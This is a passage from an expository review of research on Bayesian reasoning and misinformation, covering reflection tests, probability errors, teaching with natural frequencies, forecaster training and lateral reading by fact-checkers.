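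Two tenacious Bayesians can even move apart for a while as they read the same information. In another simulation, two people each gave 96% probability to a different wrong option out of five. Their views converged on average, but when the information was very weak, about half of the simulated pairs were still moving apart after some 40 years. With information eleven times as strong, the distance between their views typically halved within two years.

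People who give the truth no chance can never come to believe it, but they may still change their minds. If there are three options and they have ruled out the right one, they settle on one of the wrong options for a time, then switch to the other, and keep switching back and forth because neither fits the evidence for long.

Brody uses the idea to explain why many Americans kept believing that the 2020 presidential election was rigged after courts had rejected lawsuit after lawsuit. Brody thinks it is better to describe these people as reasoning correctly from extreme priors than as irrational. However, an extreme prior is not enough to explain this unless the evidence is weak. Suppose each court ruling was three times as likely if the election was fair as if it was rigged. Seven independent rulings would then raise the odds of a fair election from 1:99 to about 22:1. To remain convinced,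 a believer would also have to think that the courts would have ruled the same way after a rigged election, or that one hidden influence lay behind all the rulings. Distrust of the courts would then explain much of the believer's conviction, and we would have to ask whether that distrust was reasonable.

Deliberate falsehoods can also mislead people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Brody treats these falsehoods as a bias hidden in the noise. If the bias is strong enough and readers don't know about it, they will become more and more certain of the wrong answer. Like the recipient of the mail-order prophet's letters, they calculate correctly but leave out a possible explanation. Brody and a colleague found earlier that readers can avoid most of the harm if they know how false reports tend to be distributed, even if they can't tell which reports are false. However, people who expect falsehoods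 can also dismiss inconvenient truths as false.

### Why Bayesian explanations are hard to test

Ceccarini, Capuozzo and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Breaking (Fake) News* that people who believe false news may be responding rationally to their situation. They asked 651 people in Italy to judge headlines about COVID-19 during the national lockdown, and 460 people to judge political headlines a year later. The same personal characteristics, such as conspiratorial beliefs and education, predicted how well people told true news from false on both subjects, although the pandemic news mattered far more to people's lives. The researchers suggest that people made errors because reliable information was scarce and the media contradicted one another. Under Bayes' rule, such weak evidence leaves people close to their priors.

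People's untrained judgements may already follow Bayes' rule, but the questionnaires measured personality and attitudes, not what people had believed beforehand or how strong they thought the evidence was. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether someone reasoned badly or reasoned well from a bad prior.

*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* distinguishes readers who take a statement at face value, readers who ask why the speaker is making it, and readers who ask what the speaker wants them to think everyone believes. It predicts that readers who are partly aware of a speaker's tactics may be easier to fool than readers who are unaware of them. If so, a little training in suspicion could do harm. But the model was tested on collections of fact-checked claims, using nine types of simulated reader, so the results do not show that real people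 behave this way.

Thaler's experiment is more convincing than these after-the-fact explanations because each participant's own guess determined what Bayes' rule required. The experiments with mostly true and mostly false feeds are also more convincing, because the researchers controlled the base rate.

### Following the rule without knowing it

Brody compares some everyday judgements to catching a ball, which people do without consciously solving Newton's equations. Similarly, the participants who adapted to their feeds learned a base rate and used it without anyone telling them to. People therefore do not need to know Bayes' rule to act on it in familiar surroundings, and these results support the view that ordinary judgement can approximate it.

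These findings do not show that untrained judgement is good enough to reject false stories. The people in the mostly true feed missed more of its false headlines because they had adapted to it, and a tenacious Bayesian can be wrong for years. To know whether people can reject false stories, we have to measure their accuracy rather than their agreement with Bayes' rule.

The results also do not show that knowing the rule would be useless. It could help most where experience gives no guidance or is misleading. Someone who knew the rule could notice that green cabs are rare, or that a message from an unknown source is no evidence of the source's honesty. They could also ask whether they distrust a newspaper because of its record or only because they disagree with it. A person could ask this without using any numbers, but would still have to think of it.

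## Whether people who are better at probability are harder to fool

Some people question their first answer more readily than others. Psychologists usually measure this tendency with the cognitive reflection test. Its best-known question asks for the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when the pair costs $1.10. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

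This question involves no uncertainty. To answer it, a person has to notice that 10 cents doesn't work and do a little algebra, but doesn't have to estimate a prior, weigh evidence or think about base rates. Someone could get full marks on the test and still say that the cab in the taxi-cab problem was 80% likely to be green. The test measures a willingness to think again rather than Bayesian skill. A person needs that willingness for Bayesian reasoning, but also for looking up a source.

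### Reflective people and false headlines

Much of the research linking this test to fake news builds on *Lazy, not biased*, which Pennycook and Rand published in 2019. They showed 800 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines. One false headline claimed that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night. People who scored higher on the reflection test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, with a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a second study with about 2,600 people, the correlation was 0.22. The link was only slightly weaker after Pennycook and Rand controlled for age, gender, education and political conservatism, and it remained when they left out headlines that participants had already seen.

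A correlation of 0.27 is modest. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half on the reflection test has about a 59% chance of being in the top half for discernment, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Pennycook and Rand also asked a separate group how likely each of 44 political headlines was to be true. Participants with high reflection scores believed the implausible headlines less than other participants did, and the plausible ones more. Whether a headline favoured their own party made no clear difference to this pattern.

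This resembles both giving weight to a prior probability and asking whether a story fits what is known. It worked because the implausible headlines in the study were mostly false. A reflective person who relied only on plausibility would have been slow to believe the leaked Signal chat.

### What 31 experiments found

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. The experiments ran from 2006 to 2023, according to Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* People judged about 68% of the headlines correctly. On the researchers' scale, where zero means guessing, average discernment was 1.19. The table gives the difference each factor made to discernment and response bias.

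| Factor | Discernment | Tendency to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on the reflection test | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (unclear) | +0.10 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | +0.10 (unclear) | +0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | +0.16 (unclear) | +1.03 |

Reflection was the personal characteristic most strongly linked with discernment. Reflective people were also more suspicious in general, so testing them only on false headlines would have exaggerated their skill.

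More educated people were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were slightly more inclined to believe both kinds, although Pennycook and Rand had found that education gave a small advantage. Schooling seems to matter much less than willingness to reconsider an answer.

Familiarity and partisanship mostly affected response bias. People were much more likely to believe a headline they thought they had seen before, whether or not it was true. The familiarity figures come from only six of the experiments and rely on what people said they had seen, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. People were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics. Familiarity may explain some of this, because people see more news that favours their own side.

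Unlike Pfänder and Altay, Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that displayed a headline's source (+0.44). Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so neither is conclusive. If Sultan and colleagues are right, some of people's discernment comes from knowing which publishers to trust, and they can't get that knowledge from skill at probability.

### Newer evidence from four countries

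Later studies have mostly confirmed the link with reflection, though its size varies. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines and found a correlation of 0.30 between reflection and discernment. The correlation between discernment and actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, was 0.28. Both links appeared again in a second study, in which 222 people in the United States and Britain judged claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

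Hubeny and colleagues also tested a Bayesian explanation of partisan bias. If people accept welcome claims because they have strong priors, people who hold their beliefs less firmly should be less biased. But no trait the researchers measured, including humility about one's own opinions, was reliably linked to the bias in both studies. This is a weak test, because a general humility questionnaire doesn't measure what someone already believed about a particular claim.

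Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, found a smaller correlation of 0.18 between reflection and discernment among 634 people at Chilean universities, who judged headlines about COVID-19 in late 2023. Belief in pseudoscience correlated more strongly with discernment, at −0.37. The participants got about nine in ten headlines right, which left little room for reflective people to do better. Their discernment scores on half of the headlines also correlated only 0.40 with their scores on the other half, and measurements this noisy tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

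*Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent studies. It surveyed a representative sample of 3,025 Italians in the summer of 2024 and gave each person six headlines about vaccines, climate change or the war in Ukraine. It asked people how much they enjoyed thinking hard, instead of giving them the reflection test. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with only 0.09 more correct answers out of six, so people at opposite ends of the scale differed by about half a correct answer.

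Attitudes to science made more difference. Respondents gave 0.25 fewer correct answers for each extra point on a scale of populism about science, which measures distrust of academic experts and faith in ordinary people's knowledge. Right-wing respondents also did worse, and education again had no clear effect. People who disliked uncertainty did slightly better, though many researchers expect them to be easier to fool. Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that the task made these people afraid of giving a wrong answer, and therefore more careful.

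### Errors about probability itself

Few studies in this field measure skill at probability directly, and most of those that do concern the conjunction fallacy and belief in conspiracy theories. In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, Brotherton and French (2014) gave 91 members of the public in London short stories to read. In one story, Patrick works for a pharmaceutical company and discovers that one of its drugs is associated with heart disease. Participants estimated the chances that a computer failure destroyed his data, that he was taken off the project, and that both happened.

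People who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories, such as the claim that British intelligence plotted to kill Princess Diana, committed the conjunction fallacy more often. They did so even when judging stories that didn't involve a conspiracy, including one about students visiting a pub with a beer garden. A second study, of 95 undergraduates, gave similar results.

*Statistical Bias and Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories*, by Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, describes the correlation in the London study as moderate, a word psychologists usually apply to correlations of about 0.3. Their own study of 246 people, most of them undergraduates, also linked conjunction errors to conspiracy belief. Belief in the paranormal had a stronger link with a different error, misjudging randomness, such as thinking that six heads in a row are less likely than one particular mixed sequence of heads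 and tails.

A study of coronavirus conspiracy theories by Albert Wabnegger and colleagues again found a link with conjunction errors. According to PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction fallacy* (2021), the researchers could not tell whether the errors lead to the beliefs or the reverse. Someone who already distrusts drug companies may easily imagine that Patrick's bosses wiped his data and then removed him, and so find the combination more natural than either event alone. This explanation works less well for the beer garden example, where there is nothing to suspect.

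Conspiracy belief is also only modestly correlated with being bad at judging news. Hubeny and colleagues found a correlation of −0.14 between a conspiratorial outlook and discernment about political headlines, and Puebla and colleagues found one of −0.30 for headlines about COVID-19. If conjunction errors had a correlation of 0.3 with conspiracy belief, and were related to news judgement only through it, we would expect their correlation with discernment to be between about −0.04 (0.3 × −0.14) and −0.09 (0.3 × −0.30). The errors could also affect news judgement in other ways, but Brotherton and French could not test this because they did not ask anyone to judge headlines.

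There is even less evidence about base-rate neglect. In 2007 Dagnall and colleagues gave people problems about base rates, conjunctions, randomness and expected winnings, and compared their answers with their belief in the paranormal. Misjudging randomness predicted that belief best, so the study doesn't suggest that base-rate neglect is especially important. Belief in ghosts or telepathy is also a poor substitute for a test with true and false news.

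In *Cognitive Processes and Personality Traits Underlying Four Phenotypes of Susceptibility to (Mis)Information*, Piksa, Noworyta and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how people update their beliefs. They asked 184 Americans to estimate their own chances of suffering misfortunes such as robbery. After each estimate, participants saw a supposed average risk and could revise their answer. For example, someone who said 20% might see an average of 24.4%, and a revised answer of 22.2% would count as moving halfway to that average.

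The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by how much they believed true and false headlines. Their summary of how the groups differed lists sensitivity to feedback and several personality traits, but not belief updating. Even a clear difference in updating would have been hard to interpret, because the test has no correct answer. Someone with good locks and a quiet street may be right to stay at 20%, and someone who moves all the way to 24.4% may just be trusting a figure that the researchers made up.

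### Whether skill with numbers makes people more partisan

Skill at probability could make people easier to fool with news they welcome if they use that skill to defend their politics. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that people who are good with numbers can be more politically divided than others over data on a subject such as gun control, a pattern researchers call motivated numeracy.

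An invented example shows how comparing counts instead of proportions can mislead people. Suppose 300 cities ban people from carrying handguns and 100 do not. Crime falls in 200 of the cities with a ban and in 80 of those without one. That is 67% of the cities with a ban and 80% of the others, so the figures suggest that the ban does not work. Someone who compared only the counts might think it does, because 200 is more than 80.

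A supporter of the ban who is good with numbers may be happy with the first impression and stop there. An equally skilled opponent has a reason to keep calculating, and works out the percentages. People who can't work out percentages would all stop at 200 and 80, whatever their politics. Skilled people would therefore disagree with each other more than unskilled people would.

If people treated news in this way, reflective people would be more likely than others to believe false headlines that suit their politics. Pennycook and Rand found no sign of this. In their larger study, the correlation between reflection and belief in such headlines was −0.20 for Clinton supporters and −0.14 for Trump supporters. They suggest that thinking harder helps with headlines because people can judge how plausible a headline is, whereas few people know enough climate science to work out the right answer about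 global warming.

The false headlines may also have been too absurd for anyone to defend, so Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) added misleading headlines about real events in *Beyond “fake news”*. One such headline reported a Trump interview mainly by calling his remarks stupid. The study recruited 1,973 Americans in two samples. Some judged whether each headline was accurate and unbiased, and the rest said whether they would share it. Reflective people were again no more likely than less reflective people to accept misleading headlines that suited their politics.

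Kahan's view found some support in Republicans' judgments of true headlines. In the sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, more reflective Republicans were more likely to accept true headlines that favoured their party (a correlation of 0.22) and less likely to accept those that favoured Democrats (−0.21). In the other sample, which resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and region, the correlations were only 0.06 and −0.07.

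Sultan and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind across their 31 experiments. The tendency to believe welcome headlines was stronger among reflective people, by 0.16 on the scale used in the table. Reflection improved discernment by much more, 0.66, and did so whether or not a headline suited people. They advise caution because the effect is so small, and note that studies with large, representative samples have failed to reproduce motivated reasoning of this sort. They suspect the results conflict partly because some researchers measure skill with numbers and others measure reflection or education.

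On balance, thinking harder seems to help partisans judge headlines, though it does not remove their bias. The evidence on numeracy is less clear because the headline studies mostly used the reflection test. Ross and colleagues gave one of their samples a numeracy test but did not report any results for it in the main text of their article.

### Other explanations for the correlations

People who pay attention to a survey will probably do better on every part of it. If attention correlates at 0.5 with both reflection scores and discernment, and nothing else connects those two, they will still correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is about what Pennycook and Rand found. Sultan and colleagues found that the recruitment website mattered almost as much as reflection. Discernment was 0.60 higher among people from Mechanical Turk than among those from Lucid, another survey provider. The researchers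 list attention to the task as one possible reason.

The reflection test also measures several abilities at once. Hubeny and colleagues note that its original three questions all require mathematics, so a high score may reflect numeracy as well as a willingness to think again. Many researchers now add four questions that need no calculation, but this doesn't separate reflection from general intelligence or knowledge. A person who reads widely may find a claim implausible because it conflicts with other facts they know, without being better at weighing evidence. Leaving out headlines that people have already seen doesn't remove this advantage.

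Even if reflection itself makes people harder to fool, teaching them probability might not have the same effect. People who have learned Bayes' rule still have to notice when to use it. The doctoral students in Tversky and Kahneman's study knew the conjunction rule, but most failed to notice that it applied to the Linda problem.

The weak results for education don't show that such lessons would fail, since most years of schooling include little or no practice in weighing doubtful reports. Few of the people surveyed are likely to have used Bayes' rule on a headline, so we can't infer from their scores how well they would judge news if they were taught to use it.

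## What happens when people are taught probability

Bayes' rule is hard to teach, partly because many people get the wrong answer even when a problem supplies every figure they need. Suppose that 2% of the stories on a website are false. Sixty percent of the false stories rely on a single unnamed source, as do 5% of the true ones. If a story relies on a single unnamed source, how likely is it to be false?

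Whole numbers make this easier. Out of 1,000 stories on the website, 20 are false and 980 are true. Twelve of the false stories and 49 of the true ones rely on a single unnamed source. So 12 of the 61 stories with a single unnamed source are false, or about 20%.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. A person would get them by tallying the stories one at a time. The tally already reflects the base rate, because false stories are rare on this website and only a few can be among the 61. Someone working from the percentages has to multiply 2% by 60% and 98% by 5%, add the results, and then divide, while someone with the counts only has to add 12 to 49 and compare 12 with the total.

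### Experiments with counts

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested whether counts help people who have had no lessons. They gave 15 problems, including the mammogram and taxi-cab problems, to 60 students at the University of Salzburg who did not know Bayes' rule. Each student tried every problem twice, a week apart and in different versions. The researchers marked an answer correct only if the number was right and the method was sound, though they excused arithmetic slips.

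The students reasoned correctly in 16% of their answers when the problems used percentages, and in 46% when they used counts. A shorter version of each problem included the result of one of the steps. In the website problem, this would have been the fact that 61 stories relied on a single unnamed source. With this help, the students reasoned correctly in 28% of their answers with percentages and 50% with counts.

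The students' notes also showed how they went wrong. The table applies some of their methods to the website problem.

| What the student works out | Answer to the website problem | Share of all answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| False stories with an unnamed source, out of all stories with one (correct) | 12 out of 61, or 20% | 35% |
| False stories with an unnamed source, out of all stories | 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2% | 14% |
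| Share of false stories that have an unnamed source | 60% | 6% |
| That share minus the same share for true stories | 55% | 2% |

Someone who answers 60% or 55% has neglected the base rate. But the most common mistake was to take the base rate into account and forget to exclude the stories that have a named source, which gives 1.2%. A lesson that only warned about base-rate neglect would not correct this mistake.

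Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think counts work because minds evolved to learn from cases met one after another, whereas percentages became common only in the 19th century. The benefit could also come from the simpler arithmetic. Either way, the counts have to reflect the base rate. In a second experiment, with 15 students, it made little difference whether a problem gave the probability that one person had a disease or the percentage of people who had it. The students reasoned correctly in 66 of 540 answers to the first kind of problem and 60 of 540 answers to the second. A reader who learns that "5% of posts are false" is therefore no better prepared than one who learns that a post has a 5% chance of being false.

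Other researchers have confirmed that counts help, but the typical success rate is lower than in Salzburg. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found that counts helped less when both versions of a problem came with a picture or diagram. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that McDowell and Jacobs's full meta-analysis, published in 2017, found an average of 4% correct answers with percentages and 24% with counts.

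Weber and colleagues found that many people who received counts turned them back into percentages and then struggled with the harder calculation. In the website problem, such a person would convert "12 of the 20 false stories" into 60% and "49 of the 980 true ones" into 5%, which are the percentages the first version started with. Weber and colleagues blame school mathematics, which in Germany teaches probability mostly through percentages and fractions. People who have practised one method for years often keep using it when an easier one is available.

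Others struggle with the arithmetic itself. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) studied 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those already good with numbers. A review, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describes an experiment in which success dropped sharply when a problem needed more than one step, even if each step was a simple sum.

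Generous marking may also have exaggerated the benefit of counts in some studies. Pighin et al. (2016) criticise a study of medical tests whose marking scheme would have accepted the equivalent of "12 out of 1,000" in the website problem. They argue that its results do not prove counts helped at all. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's stricter marking avoids this objection.

### How long the lessons last

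Lessons can raise success rates much more than rewording the problem does. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course for 160 gynaecologists. Before the course, 21% of them could work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After they learned to translate the percentages into counts, 87% could. These figures do not measure how many could still do it a year later.

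In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio and his colleagues taught 113 students to solve a mammogram problem. Each group used one method, either the formula, a two-by-two table, a grid of cases or a tree of counts. All four groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the formula solved fewer problems than the others. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found something similar with a computer tutorial in 2001. People who had learned to set problems up as counts kept more of their skill than people who had learned to put probabilities into the formula.

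The choice of diagram also affects how well the teaching works. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* reports a trial of four computer-based courses with 515 participants. All four improved people's reasoning, and the best used a "double tree", which splits the cases by whether the claim is true, splits them again by whether the evidence is present, and then regroups them by the evidence. That course was also the only one that suited weak and strong mathematics students equally well.

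A person who counts cases is still reasoning explicitly by Bayes' rule, because the counts contain a prior and a likelihood ratio. These trials suggest that people who want to use the rule should learn it without the formula. They don't show whether anyone used it outside the tests.

### Training forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, a team of academic researchers, tested lessons in probability on people forecasting real events. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Each year volunteers chose from 100 to 150 questions about politics and economics, such as whether Russia would test a missile before a certain date, and estimated the chances of each event. They could change their estimates as often as they liked until the answer was known. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training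 course and others to no training.

The course never took more than an hour. It taught forecasters to start with a base rate from similar past events, adjust their estimate in proportion to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates, and watch for common errors in judging probability. This was mainly informal Bayesian reasoning in the sense used here, although the forecasters had to state their conclusions as numbers.

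The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability forecast for each outcome and what happened. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, her forecast was 0.4 too low for the event happening and 0.4 too high for it not happening, so her score is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 2.

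Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. These gains are modest, since someone who gave 62% instead of 60% to an event that happened would improve her score by about 10%. But the course was short, the researchers compared randomly chosen groups, and the advantage lasted until the end of each year, about nine months after it began. Mellers et al. found that the training improved two separate skills: calibration (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (giving clearly higher chances to events that happen than to those that do not).

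The lessons in probability may not have caused the improvement. In the first year, the researchers gave a third group a different course, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine the best and worst outcomes. It resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received, though it included some probability, such as making sure that the chances of all outcomes add up to 100%. The 113 people who took this course improved on the untrained group by 11%, and the 119 who took the probability course, which covered base rates, improved by 10%, a difference too small to matter. The researchers merged the two courses the next year and later added advice about politics, so the gains in those years cannot be attributed to probability alone either.

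There is some evidence that base rates were the useful part of the training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lessons they had used in a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than others, even allowing for question difficulty. Forecasts that relied on the advice about politics had no such advantage. However, the forecasters chose when to use comparisons with past events, and the better ones may have done so more often.

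The volunteers were also unusual. About two-thirds had some graduate education, and the results include only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Many people who read dubious stories would not spend around four hours a week on such a hobby.

### How often good forecasters calculate

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the project's forecasters were more accurate if they had been trained in probability or worked in a team that shared information and discussed its reasons. Those who thought for longer and revised their estimates more often were also more accurate. The best forecasters were good at spotting patterns, open-minded and well informed about world politics, and they treated forecasting as a skill that needed practice.

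Under Bayes' rule, people should revise their estimates often when evidence arrives in small pieces, but they can do this without the formula. Someone who raises her estimate from 30% to 35% after reading a news report has treated the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.26, even if she has never heard the term. This is consistent with Tetlock and Gardner's remark that exceptional forecasters rarely calculate with the theorem. Tetlock and Gardner knew the forecasters well, but their remark leaves open how rarely the forecasters calculated and whether calculating more would have improved their forecasts.

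The forecasting results therefore support informal Bayesian reasoning most. They also make it hard to argue that good judgement requires working through the formula, because most of the benefit went to people who had spent an hour or less learning a handful of principles.

### Courses in statistics

Several studies from the 1980s and 1990 found that university students reasoned better about probability after training in statistics. The students had usually chosen their own courses, so other differences between those who studied statistics and those who did not may explain some or all of the improvement. Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett followed undergraduates over time and found only a weak correlation of 0.16 between students' scores on a university entrance test and how much their reasoning improved. This suggests that the benefit was not limited to the most able students.

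The teaching method seems to matter. Telling people that a bias exists is the easiest way to fight it but appears to be the least effective. Practice in finding a group of similar cases reduces base-rate neglect more than a warning about it does. Feedback also helps, because people can see when things they were 90% sure of keep turning out wrong.

Better reasoning about probability does not necessarily weaken a student's belief in pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or false news. To test whether it does, researchers have to measure those beliefs before and after a course and compare the students with others who took a different one. They also have to check what the lecturer covered. A student who hears astrology debunked in class may stop believing in it because of the facts she learned, yet be just as easily fooled by a claim the lecturer never mentioned. A statistics course that never mentions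 astrology would be a better test of whether learning probability protects people from false claims, although it would also give students less help seeing where to apply what they learned.

### "Bayes for Everyone"

In *Bayes For Everyone*, Hendrickson (2025) proposes teaching Bayes' rule to children of about middle-school age, using drawings instead of the equation. In his example, someone hidden in a bush throws an American football in a perfect spiral, and the thrower is either a professional player or a mathematics teacher. There are about 1,500 professional players in the country and, he supposes, 1.5 million mathematics teachers. All the players can throw like that, but only 1% of the teachers can.

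The child draws a square and divides it into two columns, one for players and one for teachers, with widths that represent the priors. She then shades each column to a height that represents the likelihood of a perfect throw. The shaded areas stand for 1,500 players and 15,000 teachers, so the chance that the thrower is a player is 1,500 out of 16,500, or about 9%.

Hendrickson thinks children will care about the method only if it helps them with questions they already find exciting. He has taught a week-long online course on whether Bigfoot exists, and planned others on sea monsters, UFOs, psychic powers and ghosts. The UFO course would cover when to trust the media. He puts the probability that Bigfoot exists well below 1%, but believes that children who are simply told so lose a chance to sharpen their thinking. He hopes the courses will prepare them for the dubious claims they see on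 YouTube.

He does not expect the children to draw boxes in daily life, and doubts that even enthusiasts for Bayes' rule do. He thinks the boxes are mainly useful for helping people discuss their disagreements. Two people who disagree about ghosts can each draw a box, see whether they differ over the prior or the strength of the evidence, and argue about that. One parent who read the essay described a version without numbers for younger children, with an up arrow for anything that makes a claim more likely and a down arrow for anything that makes it less likely.

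The essay includes no measurements of what the children learned, and the trial of four courses is a reason to be cautious about the essay's title. One of those courses taught the "unit square", which is essentially Hendrickson's box, and suited high achievers better than low achievers. Hendrickson says that many of his pupils are gifted, so they may do well with a diagram that other children would struggle to use.

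A more serious objection is that the formula can make guesses look like findings. Hendrickson says his science adviser warned him that Bayesian reasoning can become "confirmation bias on steroids". Several readers of the essay made the same complaint, saying that in their experience, people who talk about their priors are often just giving their assumptions a scientific name, and feel more objective after doing the calculation.

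The football example shows the danger, because a child could draw the box correctly and get three incompatible answers, depending on the assumptions. As one reader pointed out, most professional players are not quarterbacks and seldom throw the ball. If only about 70 of them could throw a perfect spiral, the chance that a player was in the bush would fall from 9% to less than 0.5%. Another reader noted that the answer would be very different beside a professional team's training ground.

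One point in favour of the boxes is that readers could find these faults because Hendrickson had written his figures down. They would have found it harder to correct someone who had only said that the thrower was probably a teacher. Numbers make an argument easier to criticise when other people see them and are willing to object. A person who does the calculation alone, to confirm something they already believe, makes the belief look precise without exposing it to criticism.

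### Why the gains may not carry over to news

Researchers scored people's answers to set problems in the experiments with counts, and their predictions in the forecasting trials. Neither kind of study tested whether people could tell true news from false, or compared lessons in probability with lessons in checking sources, so these studies cannot show which lessons better protect people from invented stories.

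Probability lessons could plausibly help people reject fake news. Forecasters get much of their information from the news and have to decide how much each report should change their estimates. If training improves those estimates, it may do so by making forecasters better at weighing reports. People who have learned to look for base rates should also be slower to believe an unlikely story, such as one about a lost airliner inside a cave.

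But news stories don't come with the figures that a textbook problem supplies. In the website problem, a reader might have a rough idea that 2% of the stories are false, but is unlikely to know how many true stories rely on a single unnamed source. If that share were 2% instead of 5%, the chance that such a story is false would be 38%. If it were 10%, the chance would be 11%. A reader could reach either answer with perfect arithmetic, and would learn more by looking for a second source than by calculating again.

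Students can also tell from a textbook problem which skill it requires. Someone scrolling through a feed has even less to remind them to use probability than the doctoral students who overlooked the conjunction rule in the Linda problem. The Salzburg students had paper and spent about four minutes on each problem, far longer than most people spend on a headline.

Tournament forecasters also had a better chance to correct bad habits than news readers do, because every question would eventually have a known answer, and forecasters could see their scores and compare them with other people's. Readers may never find out that a story they believed was false, or that one they dismissed was true. The question writers were not trying to fool anyone either, whereas a hoaxer can study what readers find convincing and add it to a story.

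Training might also make people more suspicious without making them better judges. If a lesson on low priors led them to reject more true stories as well as more false ones, their discernment might not change, but the lesson would appear to work in a trial that showed them only false stories.

If discernment improves after a probability course, the lessons in probability may not be the only reason. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a course on scenarios did just as well as the probability course, which suggests that any structured encouragement to think again would have produced some of the gain. If the project had compared the probability course only with no training, the results would have looked like clear evidence for teaching probability. A trial with news stories could mislead in the same way unless some participants spent an equal amount of time learning to check sources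 instead.

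## What happens when people are taught checking habits

A reader can judge an unfamiliar website by studying it closely or by leaving it to find out what other people say about it. Media-literacy lessons have often taught the first method, usually with a list of questions about the page. Prompted by studies of professional fact-checkers, researchers in several countries have since tested lessons in the second method.

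### How fact-checkers, historians and students judged websites

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) recruited ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Each person judged real websites while thinking aloud and could leave any page to search elsewhere.

In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on a particular group. Wineburg and McGrew linked this advice to the College's opposition to homosexuality, a link that someone who read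 only the article could easily miss.

All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians did not clearly favour either site, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College's. The students liked the College's official-sounding name, its bullet points and its lack of advertisements. Seven historians commented on the references at the end of the article, which made it look scholarly. The fact-checkers left the page after 32 seconds on average to look up the organisation. Two of the historians and nine of the students never left it.

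Another task concerned minimumwage.com, which argues that higher minimum wages raise food prices and reduce job opportunities. The site says it is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes its research as nonpartisan. Neither organisation's website reveals that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers found this out, compared with six historians and ten students.

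The fact-checkers were sometimes slower than the students. They took an average of 2 minutes 8 seconds to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security, while the students took 1 minute 42 seconds. But many students relied on a partisan website or didn't confirm the answer. On a scale from 0 to 4 that rewarded good sources and confirmation, the fact-checkers averaged 3.6 and the students 2.3.

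The study was small and used websites that the researchers had chosen. The American College of Pediatricians (2023) objected that the researchers were biased and that their working paper had not been peer reviewed, though a version later appeared in an academic journal, *Teachers College Record*. The complaint of bias has some merit for the bullying task, where the researchers decided which organisation deserved more trust, but much less for the minimum wage task, because who created the site is a matter of fact.

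### Why checklists fail

One widely used checklist, the CRAAP test, has 25 questions about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. In the education magazine Kappan, Wineburg, McGrew and three colleagues applied it to minimumwage.com, which passed easily. The site had a recent copyright date, plenty of relevant material, links to university research and no spelling mistakes. Its parent institute gave a street address and a telephone number.

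The researchers also asked 197 undergraduates whether the site was reliable and let them search anywhere online. Only 5% identified the firm behind it. Some students gave reasons that a checklist might have suggested, such as an article's date or the institute's .org address, although almost anyone can register a .org address.

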